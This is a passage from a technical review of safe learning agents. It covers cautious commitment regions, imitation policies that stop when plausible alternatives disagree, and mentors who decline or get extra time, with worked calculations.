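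Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. They also prove that caution is not enough when every input is far from the familiar ones. No algorithm can then guarantee sublinear regret, because the agent can't learn by abstaining whether committing would earn 1 each time or bring an enormous loss.

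Their algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and stops committing where its experience already shows harm. For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its regret is sublinear, although the bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. An attempt within distance d of the most familiar input can lose at most Ld. The trusted region is larger for longer runs, so an agent that plans for a longer run accepts a larger single loss (own inference). That is acceptable for a company that can absorb bigger losses over a longer period, but not for a patient.

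According to Liaw and Plaut, other work with a safe fallback usually assumes that the harm at each step is bounded and that the fallback stays below the safety limit by some margin. If that margin is 0.1 units and an experiment exceeds the limit by at most 1 unit, the agent can experiment about 9% of the time and still respect the limit on average (own calculation). Averaging does not work when the harm is a death, because safer steps at other times cannot offset it.

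Stopping can also be the default for an imitator. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a policy trained in one environment and used in another, such as a car that learned on dry roads and meets a blizzard. The agent follows one policy that fits the expert's demonstrations and keeps a set of other policies that fit them equally well. It stops as soon as any of these would act differently.

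A set of 100 policies is enough to give a warning in time against nearly every rival explanation of what the expert does, because if someone draws 101 policies at random from the same distribution, the chance that one particular policy is the first to disagree is at most 1 in 101. Learning a rule that rarely stops in the old environment and adds little loss in the new one, both to within 1%, takes about 69,000 demonstrations with 1,000 candidate policies, ignoring constants (own calculation). The agent also needs recordings, without the actions, of the same expert in the new environment, so the expert must already have acted there.

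Goel and colleagues do not assume that the expert is optimal, and their guarantee weakens gradually if no candidate policy matches the expert exactly. But they compare the agent with the expert only until the agent stops, so the agent can pick up a dangerous habit from the expert without it counting as regret. They also ignore any harm after the agent stops, which is reasonable for a car that can pull over on an empty road but not for a surgeon halfway through an operation.

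### Letting the mentor decline or wait

Where a safe default exists, the mentor can also use it by declining to answer when unsure. Suppose a mentor slips once in 10,000 queries but would feel unsure in 90% of those cases. If the agent does nothing whenever the mentor declines, the slip rate falls to 1 in 100,000 (own calculation). The remaining slips are those where the mentor feels confident.

The default must also be hard to override by mistake. If Waymo had required a second remote assistant to agree before its stopped car passed the school bus in Austin, an independent check might have prevented the error, but a second person who saw the same unclear picture might have repeated it.

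Giving the mentor more time should reduce hasty answers and wrong button presses. Joshi and colleagues' method gains time by handing over control before the danger is close, which matters for a driver who needs almost three seconds to respond. Without an early handover, the agent has to keep the situation stable while the mentor thinks, which again requires a safe default. Extra time does little for a mentor who lacks the relevant facts. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw more information took longer and approved fewer unsafe requests, but the study did not separate the effect of the information from the effect of the extra time.

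Waiting and declining both cost reward, so a mentor who does either too often becomes a suboptimal one.
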